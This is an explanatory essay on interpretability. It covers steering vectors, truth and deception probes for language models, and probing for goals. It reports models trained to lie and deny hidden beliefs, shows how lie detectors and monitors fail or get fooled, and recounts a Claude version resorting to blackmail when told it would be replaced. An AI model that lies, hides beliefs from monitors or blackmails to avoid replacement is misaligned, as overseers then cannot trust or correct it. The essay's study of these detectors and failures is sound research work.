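Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the last check can reject good directions. In the three-unit network, the third unit carries the input to the output. But part of its direction, (0, 0, 1), lies along combinations of units that cancel out in the output. When they remove that part, copying from a run on 5 into a run on 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5.

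Their calculation uses what is left of the direction at its reduced length. Scaling this remainder back up to length 1 makes the output 5 again, but the same is true of the suspect direction v, because both directions then have the same remainder, (0, 2, 1)/√5. So the check can't distinguish the good direction from the bad one in this network with either calculation. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the component's output has 768 dimensions instead of one.

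Wu and colleagues also point out that the suspect direction in GPT-2 changed the model's answer only about 4% of the time, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial effect still matters, since several components often produce a behavior together. More fundamentally, Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion". They say that if a direction can control the output, that is a fact about the network.

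They are right about that, but it shows only what the network can do, not how it tracks the names when nobody intervenes. Copying the component's whole activation is a better test of what the network normally does, and the suspect direction failed that test in GPT-2.

### Asking the model what the vector means

Researchers can also ask the model to suggest a name for the vector. In 2026, researchers made difference-of-means vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Steering with the evil vector seemed to work very well, since another language model rated the steered responses 93 out of 100 for evil on average. But when the researchers asked the steered model to describe its own state, its replies were somewhat incoherent.

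They therefore taught the model a new word for each steering vector. They trained only the word's input vector, on text that the model had written while they steered it. They then asked the unsteered model what each word meant. It described the "evil" word mainly as existential dread, with only a hint of evil. It described the "sycophancy" word as warmth and the "hallucination" word as mysticism.

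This description could be an accident of how the researchers trained the word, so they tested it separately. When they prompted the model to be dreadful but not evil, the text scored about as high on the evil vector as the steered text, but its average rating for evil was only 19. When they prompted for warmth without sycophancy, the ratings for sycophancy fell from 89 to 55, while scores on the sycophancy vector stayed high. A monitor that used the evil vector would therefore wrongly flag gloomy text, such as poetry, as evil.

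The vector may not really be a dread vector. Text that was evil but not dreadful also scored high on it, only slightly lower than the dreadful text. And when the researchers trained a new word on the original evil examples instead of the steered text, the model described the word as evil. Perhaps the vector accurately summarizes the examples, but the examples were unrepresentative, since a model asked to be evil may write like a stage villain, and most real wrongdoers don't talk that way.

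### Better contrasts and finer features

A defender of steering vectors can reply that these are problems with particular vectors, and that examples differing in two ways should be replaced with examples differing in only one. For ethical frameworks, this means contrasting Kantian instructions directly with utilitarian ones, so that the shared request to apply a framework cancels out.

Xu and Sun built a vector from this better contrast. At its natural length, the vector had only about a tenth of the effect of prompting, no more than a random vector had. At higher strengths, it reached 25 to 40% of the effect of prompting before the responses deteriorated too much, while random vectors of similar length reached at most an eighth. The better contrast helped, but it left a small difference that Xu and Sun had to amplify a great deal.

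The defender can also say that a vector's failure doesn't show that the model lacks the concept. The models could distinguish the two frameworks, because prompting separated them almost perfectly. To locate the distinction, Xu and Sun copied the activations at the last position of the prompt, at every layer, from a run with a framework instruction into a run without one. This reproduced the model's probabilities for the next word, but the full response showed at most a tenth of the effect of prompting. They conclude that the model continues to draw on the positions of the instruction as it writes. If so, a model could represent a framework without having any single vector for it.

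A better contrast for correctness would include equal numbers of questions where the model assigns more probability to the right answer and questions where it assigns more to the wrong one. The effect of probability mass should then roughly cancel out. The remaining difference might be very small, however, because a model has little basis for favouring a right answer to which it assigns low probability.

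Finer features might also help, since a sparse autoencoder might separate dread from evil where a difference of means combines them. The Golden Gate feature is an encouraging example, because amplifying it made Claude 3 Sonnet talk about that bridge and not about bridges in general. But researchers could see this immediately because the bridge's name appeared in the output. Honesty has no name or word that would identify it in the output in the same way, so researchers would still have to compare a feature for honesty with features for bluntness, confidence and formality.

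### Tests for a named vector

A researcher can't estimate β in the formula β + γL from questions on which L is always about the same, because any value of γ could then produce the same change with a suitable β. The same problem arises with any other concept a vector is named after and its rival, so researchers have to vary the two separately, as with truth and tone in the toy model.

For a vector named "honesty", this suggests the following tests:

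| Test | Result that would count against the name |
|---|---|
| Steer on texts where honesty and a confident tone would lead to different answers | The answers follow the tone |
| Compare the vector with one made in the same way for politeness | Both raise the honesty score equally |
| Report the effect on each input as well as the average | Some answers become less honest, and a rival property predicts which |
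| Copy in the whole activation from a matched honest text | The answer doesn't change, although the vector alone changes it |
| Make the vector again from different examples | The new vector has different side effects |

The comparison with politeness also needs a positive control, such as a prompt that asks for honesty. If that prompt doesn't raise the honesty score more than a request for politeness does, the scoring may be too crude to detect a difference, and the vector's failure in the same comparison would be weak evidence against it.

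A vector could pass all five tests and still have the wrong name, because researchers can test only the rival concepts they have thought of. Few people would have thought to test an evil vector against dread. The model's own descriptions are a useful source of other concepts to test, even if they are unreliable, because a bad suggestion adds only one more comparison.

When a vector fails, a broader name may fit it better. The Kantian vector might pass as a vector for applying an ethical framework, though even "ethical" could be too narrow. Xu and Sun also made vectors for an economic and a legal perspective. The part shared by those two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.7 with the part shared by the ethical vectors, so much of the "Kantian" vector's effect may be to make the model answer from some stated point of view.

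## What it takes to represent honesty or deception

Suppose a chatbot writes that the Americans staged the Moon landing on a film set, and its score on a "deception" direction is high. The direction might be tracking any of these properties:

- The sentence is false.
- Most people disbelieve the sentence.
- The text is about deception, because it accuses a government of a hoax.
- Someone told the model to lie, or to play a liar.
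- The model's assertion conflicts with its own belief-like state, an internal marking of sentences as true or false that it relies on in deciding what to output.

A chatbot that repeats a false story it absorbed from its training text is mistaken. It lies only if its assertion conflicts with its own belief-like state. Even then it may not be deceiving anyone, because deception also requires an aim to mislead, which may be absent if the user asked for a conspiracy theorist's monologue. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome.

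An animal can mislead others without aiming to. A stick insect's body fools predators, and an opossum plays dead by reflex. But a poker player who bluffs acts on a view of what the opponent believes, and would play differently if the opponent believed something else. Smith and colleagues therefore recommend changing what the other party believes and checking whether the behaviour changes too. If a dog whines at the door to get into the garden, and keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining gets the door opened.

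A model can also mislead without stating a falsehood. Smith and colleagues describe a model that summarised loan applications for another copy of itself, which made the decisions. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities but penalised it for mentioning nationality, so it learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. It is unclear whether this was strategy or habit, but a detector of false statements might miss it.

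### Four standards for belief

To detect a lie, a researcher needs to find out what the model believes. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards that an internal state should meet to count as belief-like.

**Accuracy.** The state should mark mostly true sentences as true, on subjects where the model ought to know the answer, or it couldn't help explain the model's success. But researchers can test accuracy only on settled facts, where the true sentences are also the ones that are easy to verify online and that most Westerners believe. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes that Azaria and Mitchell (2023) had trained for accuracy alone, on data without negations. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40 and 60%, even after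 some training on other negated sentences. A direction that marked only whether "Paris", "capital" and "France" belong together would fail in this way, because it would give a sentence and its negation the same score and so be right about only one of them.

**Coherence.** The markings should be logically consistent and stay the same when a statement is rephrased. If a probe gives "Paris is in France" a probability of 0.9 and "Paris is not in France" 0.7, the two add up to 1.6 instead of 1. Researchers can check coherence even when nobody knows the answer, such as whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars. But a direction for what is true in a novel could also pass, because fiction can be consistent.

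**Uniformity.** The same method of reading a model's internal state should work across subjects. If the direction for "true" were reversed between statements about cities and statements about numbers, the model would be using two codes. Marks and Tegmark (2023) found different truth directions even for affirmative and negated statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein call this standard pragmatic. A model with a separate code for every subject might still have beliefs, but researchers could not read them on a subject they hadn't already studied.

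The model should **use** the state to work out what to say. Suppose a researcher edits the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false". A helpful model should then stop recommending an umbrella to someone going out in the rain, while a model with the goal of getting the person wet should start recommending one. Because the right prediction depends on the model's goals, use is harder to test for truth than for grammar, where a plural subject takes a plural verb. Use is also not enough by itself, because a model also uses states that mark tone or topic.

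A state can meet each of the four standards to a greater or lesser degree, and Herrmann and Levinstein think that calling it belief-like becomes more helpful the better it meets them. Even together, the standards may not rule out every other interpretation of a direction. A direction that represents common opinion would be accurate on settled facts and roughly coherent and uniform, and using it would help a model predict human text. Only popular errors, such as the brain myth, would distinguish it from a direction that represents truth.

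### Probes for truth and probes for deception

Researchers have built "honesty" directions from two different contrasts. Marks and Tegmark varied the truth of simple statements. Zou and colleagues (2023), in the work that named representation engineering, varied the instruction. They paired the same true scientific facts with a request to be honest and a request to be untruthful (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*). Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained a linear classifier on nearly the same data. These data contained no actual lies, so the labels recorded whether the model had been told to be dishonest.

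The classifier still worked well on lies it had not seen, with ranking scores from 0.96 to 0.999, as Jayabahu (2026) notes in *The Truth Was Never Gone*. A ranking score is the chance that a probe correctly orders a random pair of examples, one of each kind. Guessing scores 0.5, and always getting the order backwards scores 0. With a threshold meant to flag 1% of harmless responses, the classifier caught at least 96% of lies in a role-playing test. But Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found that the released code had set this threshold on individual tokens instead of whole responses. Correcting the error lowered the figure to 73.2%.

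A larger problem is whether success on instructed lies carries over to other lies. Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned 13 models to have a hidden belief or habit and deny it. One model believed that its user was a woman. It used the feminine form *allée* when translating a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, but when the user asked directly, it said it had no information about their gender. The translation is good evidence of the belief because the model relied on it without being asked about it.

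On these trained lies, the Goldowsky-Dill type of probe fell from a balanced accuracy of 0.85 to 0.52, where guessing gives 0.5. (Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared.) A new probe, which reads the model's activation as it answers the question "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. The first probe's ranking score fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so part of its drop in accuracy came from a threshold that no longer fitted. It did just as badly when the researchers put the gender belief in a prompt, which suggests that it was suited to a different kind of lie. The "did you lie?" probe did well on the prompted version, so the fine-tuning itself probably caused its drop. Another language model that read the models' written reasoning scored 0.82, but the researchers had selected cases in which the reasoning revealed the belief.

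Some newer results are more encouraging. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes detect sabotage effectively and catch deception that a model doesn't put into words. It trains linear probes at six depths, while most earlier detectors read one layer. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) checks why a probe fails by training a fresh probe on half of the new test data and scoring it on the other half. If the fresh probe succeeds, the activations carry the information and the old direction failed to capture it.

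A detector's score also depends on whether the labels are right. Smith and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Pro a benchmark scenario in which a secret service agent has reason to hide a security breach from the president. The model answered with stage directions about its ramrod posture, as if writing fiction. In another test, a user said that a correct answer would help them build a biological weapon. Gemma 3 27B gave a wrong answer but then said it was trying to disrupt the user's plan, so this is not a clear case of deception. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answer key behind a similar dataset, and that model disagreed with 34% of the labels on supposed lies.

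### Truth, obedience and role

Von Klinski and colleagues collected 8,916 answers from three models, half of them from characters such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from Orwell's *1984*. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant. These characters aren't necessarily deceiving anyone, but their answers are a good test of whether a probe tracks the assistant's beliefs or the character's.

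Most probes did well when each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, but the prompt alone then revealed which answers were false. The researchers therefore placed true and false answers after the same character prompt. They also ran a test in which the model had to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The choices were "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong brackets, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows the formatting instruction. The table gives ranking scores for Llama 3.3 70B.

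| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Brackets test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The same, plus questions with orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first three probes mostly rated "[11]" as more truthful than "(13)", so they were tracking obedience at least as much as truth. The last row shows the researchers' own probe. Its training data included true answers that disobeyed an instruction, so its perfect score on the brackets test is expected. Its score on the characters is stronger evidence that it tracks truth, because it had not trained on any characters. Other tests separated truth from a character's private beliefs and from an answer's probability, which Yu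 and colleagues proposed as the alternative to correctness. Passing all of these tests still doesn't guarantee that a probe tracks truth. In Gemma 4 31B, the "did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the three special tests but scored 0.171 on the characters.

Jayabahu created the same confusion on purpose. A prompt gives the model a secret digit, 0 or 1, which it should report correctly to an ally and incorrectly to a rival. In conversations with allies, the secret digit and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained on those conversations could be tracking either. In conversations with rivals, the two are always opposite, so a probe's ranking scores for them must add up to exactly 1.

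Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reward until it lied to rivals every time. The probe trained on conversations with allies then scored 0.006 for the truth, and therefore 0.994 for the required answer. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals still recovered the true digit perfectly, so the 0.006 alone doesn't show that the model had stopped representing the truth. However, this second probe had about twice as many examples, and it may have been reading a stored copy of the prompt. There was also little sign that the model used what the probe read, since pushing activations along the probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful.

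### Directions that change during a conversation

A direction that tracks the truth at the start of a conversation may stop doing so later. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated true from false answers to simple questions. They then told the model it was "opposite day" and added two examples of reversed answers. The direction's accuracy on general facts fell from 99% to 12%, with false answers now scoring as factual.

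Like the obedient probes, this direction might have represented the answer the situation calls for, so the researchers fitted a new one to both ordinary and opposite-day questions, with answers labelled by whether they were factually true. In longer conversations, the new direction still worked on general science questions but reversed on questions about the conversation's topic. In one script, the model praises the power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. It answered 78% of the chakra questions correctly before the script and none afterwards, when the false answers scored higher than the true ones on the "factual" direction.

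This also happened with scripts the model had not written. When the script was an argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the scores switched back and forth depending on which side the model was playing. A science-fiction story on the same theme had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the direction follows the role the model is playing, and that the model's knowledge hasn't fundamentally changed. The switching is good evidence for this, since beliefs don't normally reverse with each turn of an argument.

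Herrmann and Levinstein left open how stable a belief-like state must be over time. If a marking that follows the current role counts as belief-like, then the model sincerely believes in chakras while the role lasts, and a monitor that compares its assertions with this marking will find no conflict. Smith and colleagues may have found a case of such sincerity. After telling Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival company's model, they had great difficulty getting it to say otherwise. With the secret service agent and similar characters, a message saying that it could stop role-playing was nearly always enough.

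### One direction under four accounts

On an informational account, the direction that separates honest from dishonest instructions would represent dishonesty if its score depended more closely on dishonesty than on anything else. The brackets test counts against this, since the score also varied with obedience when nobody had mentioned honesty. The direction's training data also count against it, since they contained no lies.

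A use-based account would count the direction as representing honesty or deception if later layers used its score as information that the model was lying. A researcher could edit the score after the model had told a lie, then check whether the model still kept up the lie in its next few answers. Harding's tests require this edit to leave information about the instruction intact, which will be difficult if researchers derived the direction from the instruction alone.

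On a teleosemantic account, what the direction represents depends on what training strengthened it for. Preference tuning rewards models for giving the kind of answer people ask for, so the direction's function may be to track that a false answer is wanted. Even Jayabahu's training, which rewarded lies to rivals, would not clearly select for more than this, because the reward depended on which digit the model gave and no rival had to believe it. Training that rewarded a model only when an opponent fell for its bluff would be more likely to produce a state whose function is to track deception.

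On a conceptual-role account, whether the direction represents deception would depend on what else it is connected to. The same state should help the model determine whether Ann lied to Bob about the last train. It should also play a role when the model itself lies, for example by helping it predict that the user will be angry on finding out. A state that responds only to the word "dishonest" in a prompt has almost none of this role.

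### A crossed design

The experiments above separate some of the properties that an honesty direction might track, but none separates them all. Imagine a chatbot in a phone shop that tells a customer, "This phone is waterproof." The researcher varies four things independently:

- truth: whether the phone is in fact waterproof;
- belief: whether the product sheet that the model relies on says so;
- instruction: whether the shop's owner has told the model to be honest or to lie;
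- intent: whether the model aims to mislead the customer.

That makes 16 combinations, including odd ones such as telling the truth while hoping the customer won't believe it. The table shows how a direction for each property should score in seven of them.

| Case | Falsehood | Told to lie | Conflict with belief | Deceptive lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate answer | low | low | low | low |
| Honest mistake, because the sheet is wrong | high | low | low | low |
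| Told to lie, but gives the answer it believes | low | high | low | low |
| Game in which the customer must spot a false claim | high | high | high | low |
| Lie to make a sale, against instructions | high | low | high | high |
| The same, but the sheet is wrong and the claim is true | low | low | high | high |
| Lie on the owner's orders | high | high | high | high |

Many lie-detection experiments compare only the first row with the last, where all four directions agree. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), the benchmark Liars' Bench counts a reply as its main kind of lie if the researchers had instructed the model to deceive and the model got wrong a statement that it otherwise gets right. Falsehood, instruction and conflict with belief change together under this rule, although the study also tries its probes on other kinds of lie.

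Four of the 16 combinations are deceptive lies. If all 16 occur equally often, a direction for falsehood would detect these lies no better than guessing, because it would be high in two of the four and in six of the other twelve. The same is true of a direction that tracks the instruction. A direction for conflict with belief would be high in all four, but also in four of the other twelve, where the model says something it disbelieves without meaning to mislead.

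Directions for common opinion and for the topic of lying would give the same score in every row. To rule them out, the researcher would repeat the experiment with a brand that most people wrongly think is fragile, and with a customer who wants to talk about a scam.

A test for a direction that marks conflict between a chatbot's beliefs and its claims must include cases where it says "This phone is waterproof" and cases where it says "This phone isn't waterproof." If the chatbot always makes the same claim, a direction that marks only its belief will look like one that marks conflict. When both claims occur, no weighted sum of belief and assertion can pick out the cases where they differ. A linear probe can therefore find a conflict direction only if the model has already compared the two. If it hasn't, the monitor has to read the model's belief and compare it with the model's words.

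Researchers can't easily control what a model believes or intends. A model might ignore the product sheet, so the researcher should check in a separate conversation whether it would advise taking the phone swimming. To test for intent, the researcher could tell the model that the customer has already read a correct sheet. A model that aims to mislead should then change what it says, while one that praises every phone by habit would keep praising this one.

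### Having the concept and being in the state

A fraud investigator who never deceives anyone still has the concept of deception, which an opossum lacks even though it deceives predators by playing dead. A direction for the concept should therefore be active even when a perfectly honest model summarises a spy novel.

A monitor needs to detect when the model is being deceptive, and the direction it uses can do this without representing deception, just as a fever can reveal an infection without being about the infection. The model also doesn't need to have the concept of a lie, by any account of what having it requires. It might have learned to keep certain facts from certain people without classifying this as lying.

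The "did you lie?" probe is meant to make the model apply its concept of lying to its own last answer. This works only if the model can tell what state it was in when it answered, and Llama 3.3 70B often can't. When Cooney and colleagues asked the ordinary version of the model about four hidden habits it did not have, such as inventing citations, it said it had them in 17.5 to 20% of its answers. Two newer Qwen models did so at most 2.5% of the time.

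There may also be no single state of deception to detect. Smith and colleagues compare this to a chess program that often plays a certain kind of attack without representing that attack internally, because it runs a fresh search for each move. When a model deceives people, the causes might similarly differ each time.

### When a correlate is good enough

An engineer may reply that none of this matters if the detector goes off when it should. In a modest version of this view, which Cooney and colleagues call the "weak hope", a detector could be one of several auditing tools. It could be useful even if it responds to misbehaviour in general rather than only to deception, because the purpose is to prevent harm.

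This is a good argument when a false alarm takes little effort to check. Suppose one response in 10,000 is deceptive, and a monitor catches 73.2% of those while flagging 1% of the honest ones. Out of a million responses, it catches about 73 of the 100 deceptive ones and raises 9,999 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real, but reviewers have about 10,000 responses to read instead of a million.

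The argument fails when the correlate and deception do not occur together, and the most worrying cases are likely to be of this kind. A direction that tracks instructions to lie may miss lies the model tells without being instructed to. If training has rewarded the lies, a direction that tracks the required answer will match every lie, as Jayabahu's ally-trained probe almost always did. Ordinary training can also weaken a correlate. Jayabahu cites Taufeeque and colleagues (2026), who found that probes' average ranking score on unfamiliar tasks fell to 0.376 after reinforcement learning that did not target the probes.

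A correlate is also poor support for what Cooney and colleagues call the "strong hope" of showing with, say, 95% confidence that a model does not believe it has a certain goal. For that, a low score must be good evidence even when the model has a reason to hide the goal. On GLM 5.1, one of the most capable models they tested, the best single-layer detector that didn't read the model's reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.91, even though the researchers had asked for the lies it was tested on.

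## What it takes to represent a goal

A model could have a goal without believing that it has one, so even a perfect lie detector might not reveal what the model is trying to achieve. Alignment researchers want to read the goal itself from the model's activations. But a goal relates to the world differently from a belief, which makes it harder to identify by probing or steering.

In an interview on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, the philosopher Iwan Williams compares believing that there is beer in the fridge with intending to put some there. If the fridge is empty, the belief is wrong and ought to change, but the intention isn't wrong, and the contents of the fridge ought to change instead. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit, because a belief should match the world, while a goal state functions to make the world match it.

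Direction of fit is a problem for informational accounts. People usually intend to put beer in the fridge when there isn't any in it, so the intention carries the information that the fridge has no beer, which is nearly the opposite of its content. The other accounts are better suited to goals. A use-based account can appeal to what the system does with the state, and a teleosemantic account allows that selection can favour a state for bringing something about. On a conceptual-role account, a goal is connected mainly to the choice of means.

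### Readings and settings

A thermostat has a simple version of both kinds of state. It compares a reading r, which should match the temperature of the room, with a setting s, which the room should come to match:

heating = s − r

Suppose a thermostat runs the heating at a level equal to its setting minus its temperature reading. With a setting of 21 and a reading of 18, the heating runs at 3. Raising the setting to 24 or lowering the reading to 15 doubles this to 6. Someone who could only change the two numbers and watch the boiler couldn't tell which was the setting. Opening a window would help, because it would lower only the reading.

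If steering makes a model pursue something new, it may have changed the model's goal, or only its beliefs about how to reach a goal it already had.

A label such as "saving money" could also cover three different directions. One might detect talk of saving money, in an article about coupon collectors, for example. Another might mark that the user wants to save money. A third might steer the model toward cheap options, whether or not anyone asked for them. All three would score high when a user with little money asked for a cheap hotel and the model found one. Like a belief, the direction for the user's goal is correct if it matches the facts. If the user wants to save money, it is correct even when the model recommends an expensive hotel.

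### Knowing what the user wants

Models sometimes ignore a wish that can be read from their activations. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, wrote 120 messages in which people share something they have made, such as a birdhouse. Half the senders want recognition and half want criticism. The two versions of each message differ only in the opening clause, which reveals the wish. Kwon trained probes on the activation just before the model's reply and tested them on phrasings absent from their training data. At its best layer, the probe for Qwen2.5-3B was 100% accurate, while a classifier that used only the words of the message was 48% accurate. Probes for five other models did equally well. When the context only implied the wish, for example because the object was a birthday present or was going into a portfolio, the probes were 87 to 95% accurate, compared with 65% for the words alone.

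When the sender wanted recognition, Qwen2.5-3B avoided giving feedback in only 65% of its replies. Two other models avoided it in 57% and 60% of theirs, and the remaining three in 82% to 93%. Telling Qwen2.5-3B to consider what the sender was looking for lowered its rate to 45%.

Steering Qwen2.5-3B along a probe's direction at layer 30 raised the figure from 65% to 98%. Steering at layer 24, where the probe had been most accurate, barely changed it. Kwon concludes that models represent the sender's wish before they act on it, but cautions that many features, including ones that models use, become readable before they become steerable. Probes also distinguished wanting a difficulty heard from wanting it solved, with 71 to 86% accuracy, but steering along their directions worked no better than steering along random vectors.

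When senders had asked for blunt criticism, the successful edit cut the share of replies with feedback from 77% to 7% in one Qwen model and from 80% to 12% in another. The edit may have made the models mistake what the sender wanted, or it may have simply suppressed feedback. Kwon favours the first explanation because the direction used for the edit was nearly perpendicular to one that separated replies with feedback from replies without it. This is weak evidence, since Balp-Straffon and colleagues found that even probes trained to predict the same behaviour can be nearly perpendicular.

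A more informative test would be to tell the model to do the opposite of what the sender wants. The model should then offer more criticism if the edit makes it represent the sender as wanting recognition, but still offer less if the edit suppresses criticism directly.

### Cheese, boxes and keys

Agents that play simple games are easier to study because researchers know what training rewarded. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines a network trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

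About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels tracked the cheese's location. Each channel is a grid of activations that roughly maps the maze. The researchers replaced these channels with ones recorded in another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in that maze, the network's most likely move at a crucial junction changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. Setting one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the network towards the matching spot in the maze.

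The channels that Mini and colleagues call goal representations follow the cheese when someone moves it. When the copied channels placed the cheese far from the corner, the network ignored it, as it often ignores real cheese there. The edit therefore seems to have changed the network's representation of where the cheese was, rather than its goal. Similarly, someone who hears that their keys are in the kitchen will go there, but with the same goal of finding their keys.

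The channels might still describe and direct at once. Millikan calls a state that does both a "pushmi-pullyu representation". A leopard alarm, for example, signals that a leopard is near and sends monkeys up trees.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found better candidates for states that direct behaviour. Their agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets and one bad push can make the level unsolvable. Nobody had given the agent a planning procedure. For each square, linear probes predicted the side from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. In some levels, the routes first followed an appealing but impossible path, then switched to a longer one that worked. The predictions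 also became more accurate when the agent had extra time to compute before moving.

The probes' labels recorded what the agent later did, so the states could have been predictions of its moves or plans for them. To test this, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the vector for "never" at the squares on the short route and, at the first square of the long route, a vector pointing along it. If the states were only predictions, changing them should not have stopped the agent from taking the short route. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route, with the results for random vectors of similar size in brackets.

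| Which route the edit changed | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 94.6% (33.7%) | 90.1% (29.8%) | 98.8% (27.8%) |
| A box's path | 56.2% (31.5%) | 72.7% (30.9%) | 80.6% (4.1%) |

This is strong evidence that the states direct the agent's moves. But the states represent how the agent pursues its goal, and that goal stayed the same throughout. The experiment did not identify a state that one could edit to make the agent push boxes into corners instead of onto targets.

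Results for a language model are less clear. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, moved through grids towards a marked square. Non-linear probes identified the contents of about 70% of squares and usually placed the goal within two steps of its true position. On average, 58% of the model's wrong moves would have been right on the map the probes recovered. This suggests the model often pursued the goal with a faulty map, although some wrong moves would fit a faulty map by chance.

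Arghal and colleagues then replaced activations with ones from a grid where the goal or the agent was somewhere else. Replacing them in a single layer, at the positions where the probes had read the map, had no effect. The model's moves changed only when the researchers replaced activations in every layer at once, either at the grid itself or just before the move. The copy of the goal's location that is easiest to read may therefore not be the one that guides the model.

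### Williams's test for intentions

A goal state in a language model might also fall short of an intention. In *Intention-like representations in language models?*, Williams assesses candidates against five properties that philosophers associate with intentions:

- Directive function: the state works to bring something about.
- Distality: it can concern the distant future as well as the next moment.
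- Abstraction: it can leave details open, like an intention to get a well-paid job.
- Commitment: it settles on one option and resists reconsideration.
- Planning: it prompts a search for means and rules out incompatible intentions.

One candidate is the function vector. If a prompt lists pairs such as "rich, poor" and "young, old", a model will continue "up" with "down". Researchers extracted a vector from such prompts and added it to the model's activations while it processed the word "common" with no example pairs. The model then produced "rare".

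The other candidate comes from Anthropic's study of how Claude writes rhyming couplets. When the first line ended in "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" became active before Claude began the second line. The feature made Claude more likely to end the line with "rabbit" and also influenced the words leading up to it.

According to the abstract on PhilPeople, Williams finds fairly good evidence for distality and abstraction, and for planning in the couplets, but directive function is more complicated. Both candidates cause the right kind of output. But if a function requires a history of selection, the states of a model trained only to predict existing text may have been selected for predicting words rather than producing them. The same feature might also describe the text while the model reads a prompt, and direct the output only once the model starts to write.

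The candidates do worst on commitment. Drawing on the philosopher Michael Bratman, Carruthers explains in *The Will* that intentions tend to sustain themselves, exclude competing options and withstand temptation. In the couplet, features for other rhymes such as "habit" were active alongside the one for "rabbit", and all of them influenced the line. Williams regards this as biasing the outcome without committing to it.

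This may be too harsh, because the model may not have decided yet, just as someone choosing between two holidays hasn't yet formed an intention. A fairer test of commitment would interrupt the model, or offer it something tempting, after it had settled on an option. Models that reason in writing might do better, since they can reread a decision they have written down.

### States that affect choice without setting a goal

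Some states influence what a model chooses but don't specify a goal. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, made vectors for 171 emotions by averaging Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations on stories about characters who felt them. They had the model choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64 and converted its choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, and helping defraud elderly people scored 583.

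Activities tended to score higher the more they activated the "blissful" vector (a correlation of 0.71) and lower the more they activated the "hostile" vector (−0.74). Adding the "blissful" vector to the words describing an activity raised its score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the Elo scale used in chess, a 212-point lead means winning about 77% of the time.

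The vectors clearly affect the model's choices. But the researchers added them to the descriptions of the options, which may have made an activity seem more pleasant without changing the model's goal. Similarly, adding sugar to someone's coffee can make them choose it over tea even though their tastes haven't changed.

The emotion vectors also affected what the model did under pressure. In one scenario, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 learned that another system would replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. It resorted to blackmail 22% of the time. Adding the "desperate" vector made blackmail more common across the blackmail tests, and adding the "calm" vector made it less common. Monitoring for desperation could be useful, but the vector wouldn't show what the model was desperate to achieve.

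The vectors mostly tracked the emotion relevant to the next few words. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a state that marked a character's emotion throughout a conversation, but found no convincing one. They suggest the model could instead retrieve the emotion from earlier text when it needs it. If goals work the same way, a goal direction might be active only when the model makes a choice, and a monitor that averaged the direction's score over a long task could miss it.

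### Ends that no state stands for

A system might also pursue a goal without any internal state that stands for it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished explicit from tacit representation. A system represents something explicitly when some part of the system stands for it, as a spreadsheet cell stands for a price, and tacitly when the system only behaves as if some part did. For example, a chess program that often plays one kind of attack may represent that strategy only tacitly.

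Lewis Smith applies the distinction to neural networks. When AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess program, chooses a move after searching 200 moves ahead, there may be no single part that represents the reason. But AlphaZero is a better example of a tacit strategy than of a tacit goal, since part of the program estimates its chance of winning and the search favours moves that improve that chance. Smith's other example, a bacterium, is closer to having a tacit goal. It behaves as if it were trying to leave as many descendants as possible, but nothing inside it represents descendants.

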